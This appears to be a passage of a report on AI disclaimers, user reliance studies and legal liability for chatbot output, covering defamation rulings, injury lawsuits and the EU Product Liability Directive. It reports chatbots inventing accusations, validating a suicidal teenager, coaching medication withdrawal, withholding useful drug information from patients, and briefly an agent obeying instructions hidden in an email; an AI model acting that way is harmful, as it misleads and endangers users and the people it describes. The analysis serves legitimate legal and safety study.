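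Sources also seem to help, since they make an answer easier to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models (2025)* describes an experiment in which each participant saw eight types of AI answer, which differed in features such as explanations and links to sources. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or visibly contradicted themselves. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they only made the answers feel complete.

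### Seeing the same warning every day

People may stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, just as hospital staff can stop responding to frequent false alarms. Bo and colleagues expected their reminder to lose its effect this way. They suggested such reminders might work best for new or occasional users, or when errors are especially likely.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, reports signs of this habituation, but the evidence is weak. In the survey, 52 people rated short texts about finance, medicine and AI, with a disclaimer in different positions or none at all. For the AI texts, the average rating of the disclaimer's influence was 3.11 out of 5 when it was in a banner at the top and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. The question is a poor measure of influence, because people gave that second rating to a disclaimer that did not exist.

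Neither Todkar nor Bo and colleagues varied how often people saw the same notice. Researchers could test habituation directly by following people for several weeks, showing the notice to a random half, and including a few wrong answers at the start and end. If habituation is strong, the gap in reliance between the two groups would shrink.

Arithmetic alone gives a reason to warn selectively. If a chatbot gets 3 answers in 100 wrong and puts a notice under all of them, 97 of the notices are false alarms. If it could flag only 10 answers, including 2 of the 3 wrong ones, one flag in five would be justified. Users would have more reason to take each flag seriously, though they would get no warning about the third error.

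### Fewer disclaimers in medical answers

Chatbots' own answers contain fewer disclaimers than they used to. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 500 common medical questions, three times each, and counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice.

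| Models released in | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The trend is clear, but its starting point is based on a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model included a disclaimer in 80.7 percent of its answers on mental health but only 0.3 percent of those on drug safety and interactions, where a wrong answer can be very dangerous. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. They also used the developers' programming interfaces, so they did not count any notice that an app adds around the chat.

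For medical images, Sharma and colleagues report that the rate of disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the four 2025 models, gave disclaimers for 26 to 69 percent of images, depending on the type. Even if the other three models gave none, a simple average across the four would be about 10 percent.

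A later study, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), counted advice to see a professional separately from disclaimers. It collected 35,055 answers from 41 models to questions about 19 invented mental health cases, each written in three versions, as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient. Only 11 percent of the answers included a disclaimer that the model was an AI, not a doctor or not qualified. An AI judge found that 85 percent recommended consulting a professional, but human coders found this advice somewhat less often, so the true share may be lower.

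Disclaimer rates vary greatly between developers and between models from the same developer. Twenty-one of the 41 models gave a disclaimer in under 2 percent of answers, but Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in 91 percent. The company's later Qwen 3.8 Max almost never gave one.

These rates can't be added to Sharma's series because the questions and counting rules were different. Flathers and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included a disclaimer in 4 to 24 percent of answers, depending on who seemed to be asking, compared with 80.7 percent on the other set of mental health questions.

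The change may matter less than it seems, because "I am not a doctor" is only a disclosure, while "see a doctor about this" is safety information. Flathers and colleagues did not test whether people follow that advice. Some of the models' warnings were also specific. Of 541 answers that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a kind of sedative, for anxiety, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that other treatments come first.

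Caution can also deprive patients of useful information. One drug has US approval for binge-eating disorder. When the researchers simply asked the models what they would recommend, 92 percent of answers to clinicians included that drug, compared with 18 percent of answers to patients. Experiments on reliance would miss this loss, because patients can't accept or reject advice they never receive.

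### Laboratory tasks and daily use

The AI was wrong half the time in the experiments by Kim, Bo, Villavicencio and their colleagues. This error rate gives researchers enough errors to study but also makes warnings look more useful than they would be with an accurate system, as the break-even figures show. Errors are usually rarer in daily use, so people have less reason to stay alert.

The participants were probably also more attentive than ordinary users. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of their 656 responses under preset quality rules, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 83 of 275 people for failing screening or attention checks. These exclusions make the data more reliable, but people who fail such checks because they skim instructions are also likely to overlook a warning. In the puzzle experiment, people had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which encouraged them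 to think, whereas many chatbot users ask for advice first.

Other differences could work in the opposite direction. The participants had little to lose from a wrong answer, whereas someone asking about their own symptoms might check more carefully. The experiment on flattery was closest to ordinary use in that people discussed their own conflicts in a live conversation, and it found little or no effect on their judgement.

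A high medical score in a system card does not show how safely patients will use the model. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used leading models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. The participants did worse than the models did alone, and no better than people using their usual sources of information.

### Whether people can use a risk document

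Few users will read a system card of several hundred pages, but they might read a single page. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, designed a one-page card with the help of 12 people in three focus groups. It gives the system's purpose, its risk level under the EU AI Act, its benefits, its risks, the measures against those risks, and where to report problems.

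The team tested the card on 235 people: AI developers, compliance experts, and members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each person argued by email for or against a planned AI system, using either the card or a full-length impact report. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails.

This is good evidence that a short document can help people without technical training argue about an AI system. Bogucka and colleagues also cite research showing that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". In another study, non-experts found shorter model cards easier to understand but trusted the AI slightly less after reading them.

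Someone who writes a good email can still misunderstand the danger, and the card has no separate section for the risk that remains after safeguards. If the developer published an estimate of how many people it expects the system to harm in a year, researchers could test whether readers understand a verdict such as "low" by asking them for their own estimates and comparing the two.

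## Court rulings on false answers

Courts decide whether a warning changes who is liable for a false answer. Between 2024 and 2026, a Canadian tribunal, a judge in Georgia and a court in Munich each ruled on a false answer from an AI system. The companies all argued that the reader could have checked the answer. They lost in Canada and Germany and won in Georgia.

### A refund rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page with the actual rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied within a week. An airline employee later admitted that the chatbot had used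 "misleading words", but Air Canada did not pay the refund.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, which requires the customer to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

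Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or have to check one part of the website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

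The decision is weak evidence about disclaimers, because Rivers mentions no notice that the chatbot could be wrong. Air Canada relied on contract terms in its tariff but never gave the tribunal the text, so Rivers found that it had not proved a contractual defence. In a post to a mailing list for lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Low (2024) asked whether such terms would survive scrutiny against a consumer, which the tribunal did not have to decide. Steve Hedley, another member of the list, called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. The case does show that it may be reasonable to believe a wrong answer even when it comes with a link to the right one.

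### An invented embezzlement charge

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, editor of the gun-rights website AmmoLand, used ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had sued the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl first pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate answer, according to *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. He then supplied only a link. ChatGPT replied that it could not open documents on the internet, but after several more attempts it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

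The accusation was invented. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had been friends with Walters for more than a decade and had the real complaint. He found within about 90 minutes that the answer was false, and ABA Journal reports that he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) lists the warnings Riehl had received. He had agreed to the terms of use twice, once for a free account and once for a paid one. A warning appeared when he signed up or logged in, and a line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Riehl also admitted that ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional" answers before.

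On 19 May 2025 Judge Cason of the Superior Court in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial. She gave three reasons, each sufficient to decide the case.

- The output did not have a defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as a statement of actual facts.
- Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done, and he did not rebut an expert who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing errors.
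- Walters had suffered no damage, as he conceded under oath. He had also never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can recover punitive damages.

OpenAI's warnings counted in the first two reasons because they affected how a reader would understand the answer and were evidence that the company had taken care. Cason also relied on replies within the conversation. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, ChatGPT had replied that it could not access the internet or the link and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. These replies concerned the document that Riehl wanted summarised, so they gave him much better grounds for doubt than a standing notice under the text box.

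The judge in Walters v. OpenAI credited the company's disclaimers twice, but OpenAI would probably have won without them. Without the log-in warning, the terms and the line under the text box, Riehl would still have known the subject, had the complaint and not believed the answer, and Walters would still have had no loss. The ruling shows that a disclaimer can help a developer, but not that it can win a case by itself.

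The ruling also leaves open what happens when users do not know that an answer is invented, according to *Defamation in the AI Era*, a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Eric Goldman, a law professor, wrote on his blog in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if general disclaimers were enough to defeat a claim, there would be no point in bringing this kind of lawsuit.

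Walters had also argued that releasing ChatGPT was negligent, because OpenAI knew it would sometimes make things up. Cason rejected this because it would amount to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it has been. Any developer running a language model would then be liable for every mistake the model made.

Her reasoning leaves the residual risk with the people whom a model describes falsely. Suppose a service answers ten million questions a day about named people, and one answer in a million makes a damaging false accusation. If the developer has taken reasonable care, none of the ten people falsely accused each day can recover damages for negligence, even if they can prove their losses. Goldman adds that a market leader such as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court judges its care, so it will usually meet that standard, while smaller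 companies may not.

### A search overview in Munich

On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich I ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). The claims came from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results.

In January, someone typed the name of one publisher's online shop into Google, and autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It then listed features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps, and advised readers on what to do. Google's system had mixed in information about unrelated companies. None of the linked pages connected those companies to the publishers, and the first source listed, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers.

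The publishers emailed Google a formal complaint on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they completed. A similar overview appeared on 10 February, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

Google's main defence was that it ran a search engine. German courts do not expect search engines to check every page they link to, and generally hold them responsible only after being told of an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not apply because the overview was Google's own statement. Google's system had written it in its own words, under its own headings, and included claims found in none of the sources. Google could have checked the overview against the linked pages, although it has no practical way to verify the pages themselves. Under the search-engine rule, the publishers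 might also have had nobody to act against, because the owners of the linked pages had never made the claims.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust information from AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true but found it made no difference. In German law, a publisher can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because some people read only the front page. An overview is likewise complete in itself. This one contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check it. The court added that if everyone had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

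A simple calculation supports the court's position. If 10,000 people read a false overview saying that a publisher runs a scam, and nine in ten check it, 1,000 people still believe it. The publisher cannot make anyone check.

The court also rejected Google's argument that there was no longer any danger of repetition. By the time of the hearing, the overviews had changed, and some told readers not to confuse the shop with a dubious company. But Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty, and it could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the old text again. This is a strict approach to residual risk, because it does not accept a corrected output as proof that the fault is gone.

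The order is a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and it gives the publishers no compensation. The court rejected their request on two points, including a claim that they worked with a particular debt collector, which they had not shown to be false. In The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google said its overviews "reflect" information already on the web, an argument the court had rejected for the claims that no source contained. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal.

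Under this ruling, users' awareness that AI makes errors does not protect a company, at least when an answer is displayed without a warning. It is less clear whether a visible notice would have protected Google from liability. The court mentioned that nothing hinted the answer might be unreliable. But its general rule was that the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally remove liability for making it, and readers learn little more from a line such as "AI can make mistakes" than that they should do such research. A qualified answer would be a better defence than a notice. For example, an overview stating that no source connected the shop to the scam would have been true.

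### Why the results differ

| | Moffatt, 2024 | Walters, 2025 | Munich, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was harmed | The user | Someone the answer described, who conceded he had no loss | Companies the answer described |
| Legal claim | Negligent misrepresentation | Defamation | Injunction to protect a company's reputation |
| Does the claimant have to prove fault? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warning | None mentioned in the decision | At log-in, in the terms, below the text box and in the conversation | A label showing that AI wrote the overview, with more information behind a menu |
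| How the answer appeared | As an instruction on the airline's own website | After replies that ChatGPT could not read the document | As a plain "Yes", followed by details and advice |
| Result | C$650.88 in damages | OpenAI won | Google may not repeat most of the claims |

Unlike users, Walters and the publishers had no chance to read a warning and act on it, because other people had asked the questions. Terms of use also do not bind people who never agreed to them. In defamation cases, a disclaimer therefore helps the developer only indirectly, by changing how the reader understands the answer or by showing that the developer was careful.

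Google could not have won by proving that it had worked hard to prevent errors, because German law allows a court to stop a harmful statement without finding anyone at fault. This test is easier to meet, but the remedy is weaker, since the order prevents future harm and does not compensate for past harm. The Georgia and Munich rulings conflict less than their headlines suggest. Walters wanted OpenAI held liable for one answer that its only known reader had rejected, while the publishers wanted Google to stop showing a false claim to the public.

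Riehl's warnings were also more specific than anything in the overview. A reader who has just seen that ChatGPT cannot open a document has a good reason to doubt its summary of that document. Google labeled the overview as AI-generated, but users had to open a menu for further explanation. Even so, Cason asked what a reasonable person would believe after repeated warnings, and most readers may not respond to warnings as she assumed. Experiments suggest that standing notices do little to change how much people rely on AI.

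Another difference is how finished the answers looked. The more confidently a product presents its answer as the end of the search, the harder it is for the company to argue that the reader should have kept searching. Companies that sell AI as a way to save time generally face this difficulty, because users save part of that time by not checking the answers. Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability* cites an editor at The Information who thought the Munich decision was defensible for much the same reason.

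### Cases still in progress

American courts may not be as favourable to developers as the Walters ruling suggests. Section 230, a federal law, protects websites from liability for information that someone else provides. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that this law would protect Google's ordinary search results but probably not its AI, because a company that generates a false accusation has provided the information itself. The law firm Quinn Emanuel considers the question unsettled.

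Volokh's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) counts nine libel suits filed over AI output in US courts by mid-June 2026. In the two newest, the plaintiffs allege that AI summaries overstated the accusations in real documents. Warnings about invented facts may help a developer less in these cases, because a reader who follows the link will find a real document containing accusations and may see no need to read further.

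In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the most informative decision since Walters, a Delaware judge refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss a lawsuit against Google (Adams, 2026). Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, had sued over 22 statements by Google's AI, including invented criminal convictions. Google does not contend that the statements are true. The decision does not find Google liable, because at this stage the judge had to accept Starbuck's allegations and decide only whether he could conceivably win.

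Google relied on Walters and argued that its warnings made it unreasonable for anyone to believe the output. Adams rejected the comparison. The Georgia judge had ruled after both sides gathered evidence about which warnings Riehl saw. Adams, in Delaware, did not know whether Google's disclaimer was prominent, what it contained, or how Google presented it to the people asking about Starbuck. Delaware law also does not require a plaintiff to prove that a reader believed the false statement, so a reader's private doubts would help a defendant less there than they did in Georgia.

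A developer that relies on a disclaimer therefore needs evidence of the warnings the user saw. OpenAI was able to produce Riehl's account records, screenshots of the warnings and his testimony. A developer whose answers reach millions of people through many products would have to show which notice accompanied which answer, and the notices may have changed since then.

Starbuck alleged that a reply he received from Google's AI put the number of users given its false statements about him at 2,843,917. Google argued that this figure was unreliable, since Starbuck's whole case was that the AI made things up about him. Adams would not disregard the figure before the parties had gathered evidence, but noted that Starbuck might struggle to prove later who had received the statements.

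Complaints from the people affected could matter more than general warnings. Because the parties agree for now that Starbuck is a public figure, he will have to prove that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. This is very hard to show for an error that nobody at the company has seen. But Starbuck sent letters to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and all 22 statements date from 14 August or later. If the letters identified the same falsehoods, Google can no longer call them unforeseeable, and a general notice that AI makes mistakes would be a weak defence.

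Quinn Emanuel advises developers to set up a complaints procedure, since ignoring a complaint is "a bad fact". It cites an earlier suit in which Starbuck alleged that Meta had failed to correct false claims after repeated notice. The two sides settled in August 2025, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI. Settlements set no precedent, and private arbitration usually doesn't either. In October 2024, a federal court sent a case against Microsoft to arbitration. The case concerned Bing's AI, which had merged an aerospace educator's biography with that of a convicted terrorist with a similar name.

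In a Minnesota case, the solar company Wolf River Electric alleges that a Google AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it for deceptive practices. The overview was available to the general public and cited sources that did not support the claim. The company says that customers cancelled contracts, and it seeks between $110 million and $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to state court. If it reaches judgment, the court will have to decide how much weight to give a warning when, unlike in Walters, readers had no special knowledge and the company can quantify its losses.

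## Injury claims and the EU Product Liability Directive

The rulings on false answers dealt with refunds and reputations, but after a death or an injury, people usually sue over the product itself. If the product carried a warning, the questions are whether the warning was adequate and whether the design was defective despite it. American courts are starting to face both questions in cases about chatbots. The European Union has partly answered them in its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

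### Warnings and safer designs

An adequate warning states the danger, makes clear how serious it is, and reaches people in time to act on it. A product can be defective solely because the manufacturer gave no such warning about a danger it should have foreseen. Even with a good warning, a product can still be defective in its design. For example, a table saw with a large, clear label about losing fingers can be defective if a blade guard would have been cheap and practical.

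American courts often look for the rule in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It binds no court until a state adopts it. *Remove Child Before Washing*, an article on warnings and dangerous designs, quotes comment l to section 2. If a manufacturer can reasonably design a risk out, it must do so instead of relying on a warning that leaves "a significant residuum of such risks". If no safer design is reasonable, adequate warnings are normally enough. The comment ends: "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design."

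The previous Restatement was more favorable to manufacturers. Its comment j let a seller assume that people would read and heed a warning, so a product that was safe when used as the warning directed was not defective. The experiments on chatbot notices give little support to that assumption. Ausness's *When Warnings Alone Won't Do* describes the newer position, in which an adequate warning is one of several factors a jury considers when weighing a design's risks against its usefulness.

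In a hypothetical case, a chatbot gives harmful replies to 1,000 people in crisis each year. If one in ten heeds a notice to seek help elsewhere, 900 remain at risk. If the developer could pass such conversations to a human helpline, and this worked four times in five, only 200 would remain at risk. Under comment l, the developer could not rely on the notice unless it had a good reason, such as cost or lost usefulness, for rejecting the helpline.

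Evidence that people ignore warnings makes a claim over a missing warning harder to prove. The claimant generally has to show that a proper warning would have prevented the harm, although some US states presume that people would have heeded it. The same evidence strengthens a claim about design, because it shows how much risk remains even with a warning.

The two best-known chatbot cases began in Florida and California, which have their own tests for defective design. Both states let a jury ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Under that test, a warning might help a developer by lowering what consumers expect. California also has a second test, under which the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury.

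### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, the company's role-play chatbot. Garcia alleged that the app was defectively designed and that the company failed to warn of its dangers. The company denied the allegations.

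In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that she treated the chatbot as a product because the allegations focused on specific design features. She limited this to defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age checks, and excluded the ideas expressed in the conversations. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. Conway allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

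Courts now focus on features in other software cases too. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), they look at whether a particular feature works like something product law already regulates, such as a safeguard or a default setting, and need not decide whether all software is a product. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* describes a Californian example. In June 2026 a judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed her, regardless of the content she had seen. Meta expects to win on appeal.

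The distinction between design and speech is harder to draw for a chatbot than for Instagram, because the developer's model writes the content. A tendency to flatter users is part of the design, but it appears only in what the model writes. A developer could therefore describe almost any complaint as being about speech, and a claimant could describe the same complaint as being about design.

Character.AI's chats came with a notice that everything the characters said was made up. Garcia's complaint was that her son had become dependent on the characters, which can happen even when a person knows they are invented. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a plain label identifying a chatbot as AI had no detectable effect on people's judgement.

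Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, before trial, so no jury decided whether the notice was adequate or the design was defective.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his despair and helped him plan his death. MLex's *OpenAI* lists defective design and failure to warn among their claims.

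OpenAI denies responsibility. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* reports the company's argument that Adam showed risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT and broke terms prohibiting its use for suicide or self-harm. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* adds that the company blamed "unforeseeable" and "improper" use, and pointed to the clause under which users agree not to rely on output as their only source of truth.

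That clause does little as a warning because it concerns factual errors, while the parents' complaint is mainly that the chatbot went along with a distressed teenager for months. Checking the chatbot's facts would not have protected him. The ban on discussing self-harm has a different weakness as a defence. American manufacturers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee, and a company that forbids a use in its terms has plainly foreseen it. Breaking the terms could still matter if a jury divides responsibility between the parties.

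OpenAI has a stronger argument in what ChatGPT told Adam. Orlins, a New York public defender who is very critical of OpenAI, reports in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times* that OpenAI stated in its filing that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. A referral to a helpline is a far better warning than a contract clause because it is specific and arrives when someone needs it. Orlins also reports the parents' allegation that the company's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm.

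But if both figures are right, the referrals also help the parents' case. They suggest that OpenAI's system could detect the danger and kept repeating a response that was not working. The question under comment l would then be whether a stronger measure, such as ending the conversation or alerting a parent, was reasonable. Thubron reports that OpenAI later stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, so some stricter design was possible. OpenAI could answer that a stricter design can also do harm, because a teenager who has told nobody else may lose the only place where they had raised the subject.

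No jury has decided any of these claims. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined the Raines' case with 11 others against OpenAI on 3 February 2026. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Judge Stephen Murphy paused all the cases, including any further challenges to the legal basis of the claims, until a new judge took over. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on 1 December.

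### Evidence from other suits

A claimant alleging a design defect usually does best by pointing to a safer design. This is difficult with a language model because nobody can trace a particular reply to a particular line of code. Two lawsuits filed in 2026 try to overcome this by relying on OpenAI's own conduct.

The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose, allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs and warned him of the risks, but gave him advice in the manner of a doctor after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024 (CNA, *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court*, 2026). If that is true, OpenAI's previous product had the safer design. OpenAI replied that the version Nelson used is no longer available and that ChatGPT "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care". The parents also cite a California law that stops AI companies from arguing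 in their defense that a chatbot caused the harm autonomously.

Bowen Wan had epilepsy, and her parents allege that ChatGPT guided her off her medication before her death. Their lawsuit relies on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that the rules did not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but gave less authority to the guidance against regulated medical advice. The family argues that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the stronger protection. A firm rule was possible, but it would not necessarily have been better overall, because a ban on medication advice would also block harmless and useful answers. OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. The company had not answered the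 suit in court when the article appeared.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes their allegation that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. Marketing bears on whether a warning is adequate, because a warning under the chat box is less convincing to someone who has just read that the product is safe.

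Warnings to users cannot protect people who never used the product. Survivors of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and relatives of victims are among the plaintiffs in 41 suits against OpenAI. They allege that the company should have alerted the police after its safety system flagged the attacker's account, and that two employees had recommended doing so. OpenAI replied that the case did not meet its threshold for contacting the police, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026).

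OpenAI also argues in that case that ChatGPT is a dynamic online service, not a static, tangible product. It made a similar argument about the shooting at Florida State University, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). If judges agree, product defect claims would fail regardless of the warnings, and claimants would have to prove negligence or find another legal basis.

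### Software as a product in the EU

That argument would fail under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), which defines software as a product. Recital 13, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Directive's articles, covers software that people use over the internet as well as on their own devices, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A free service also counts if the company supplies it commercially.

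The Directive replaces a 1985 law, and member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It originally covered products placed on the market "after 9 December", while the old law covered those placed before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on the day itself. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* closed this gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

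An older chatbot can come under the new law if its manufacturer substantially modifies it, including through an update or continuous learning, because the product then counts as newly on the market. Unless other safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. A major new model in an existing app could qualify.

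Under the Directive, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. In *Walters*, Judge Cason refused to impose strict liability on OpenAI because it would make a developer pay for every mistake. The Directive's strict liability is narrower, covering only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for professional purposes, and loss of non-professional data. People who lose only money or reputation, like most people harmed by a false answer, have to claim under another law.

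The Directive also excludes information. Recital 13 gives the content of media files and e-books as examples. The EU's Court of Justice took the same approach under the old law in 2021, when it held that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction.

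Wrong medical advice from a chatbot seems to differ from the newspaper's advice, though a developer could argue otherwise. The newspaper's paper and ink worked perfectly, whereas a chatbot's answer results from how the software runs, and under recital 32 a manufacturer is responsible if it "designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" that causes harm. But the recital does not mention text answers, so the question will probably stay open until the Court of Justice decides it. The same question does not arise when an agent deletes someone's family photographs.

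### Contracts and warnings under the Directive

Under Article 15, a contract cannot limit or exclude liability to the injured person, so the caps of $100 or a year's fees in chatbot terms would not apply to these injuries. National law cannot set a financial ceiling either.

Because the Directive doesn't let developers cap their liability for injuries by contract, they have more reason to spend on safety. Suppose a fault in a health chatbot injures ten people a year, with losses of €200,000 each, and a fix costing €1.5 million a year would prevent nine of the injuries. If the developer's terms could cap each claim at €100, the fix would save the developer €900 a year. Under the Directive it would save €1.8 million, more than it costs. If only half of the injured people sued and won, it would save €900,000, less than it costs, so the incentive also depends on how hard it is to bring and win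 a claim.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider labelling and instructions among other factors, but under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". Comment l is similar, except that under comment l an adequate warning is normally enough when no safer design is reasonable. The Directive contains no such rule, so a court could find a product defective even if no safer design was reasonable.

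Under the recital, some misuse is also foreseeable, including mistakes caused by lack of concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A developer would struggle to defend itself by arguing that a tired adult or a 13-year-old should have checked an answer.

Warnings can still reduce what a developer pays, because a court may lower the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. If a chatbot clearly told someone to call an ambulance and they chose not to, a court might assign them 30 percent of the blame and award €70,000 of a €100,000 loss. A standing notice that AI can make mistakes gives much weaker grounds for a reduction, because it does not identify which answer to distrust.

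Under the Directive, if an attacker hides instructions in an email and an AI agent follows them, the attacker's part in the harm does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim, as long as the agent was defective.

### Proving the defect

Claimants rarely know how a model works, so the Directive allows courts to presume a defect in some situations. The developer can always try to rebut the presumption.

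- The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence after the claimant has made a plausible case.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- The technical difficulty of proving the case is excessive, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

The presumption about safety rules makes the duties in the AI Act relevant to injury claims. If a provider of a high-risk medical system never tested it against a threshold, and a patient suffers the kind of injury that testing should prevent, the patient may not need to prove the defect separately. The presumption will matter less for ordinary chatbots. Most are not high-risk systems, the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and neither the Code of Practice nor a technical standard is mandatory.

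Under the Directive, complying with the rules protects a manufacturer from liability only if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect. Following a standard that lets the provider decide how much risk is acceptable would not cause a defect, so a developer could judge its residual risk acceptable by an approved method and still have to compensate the people its product injures.

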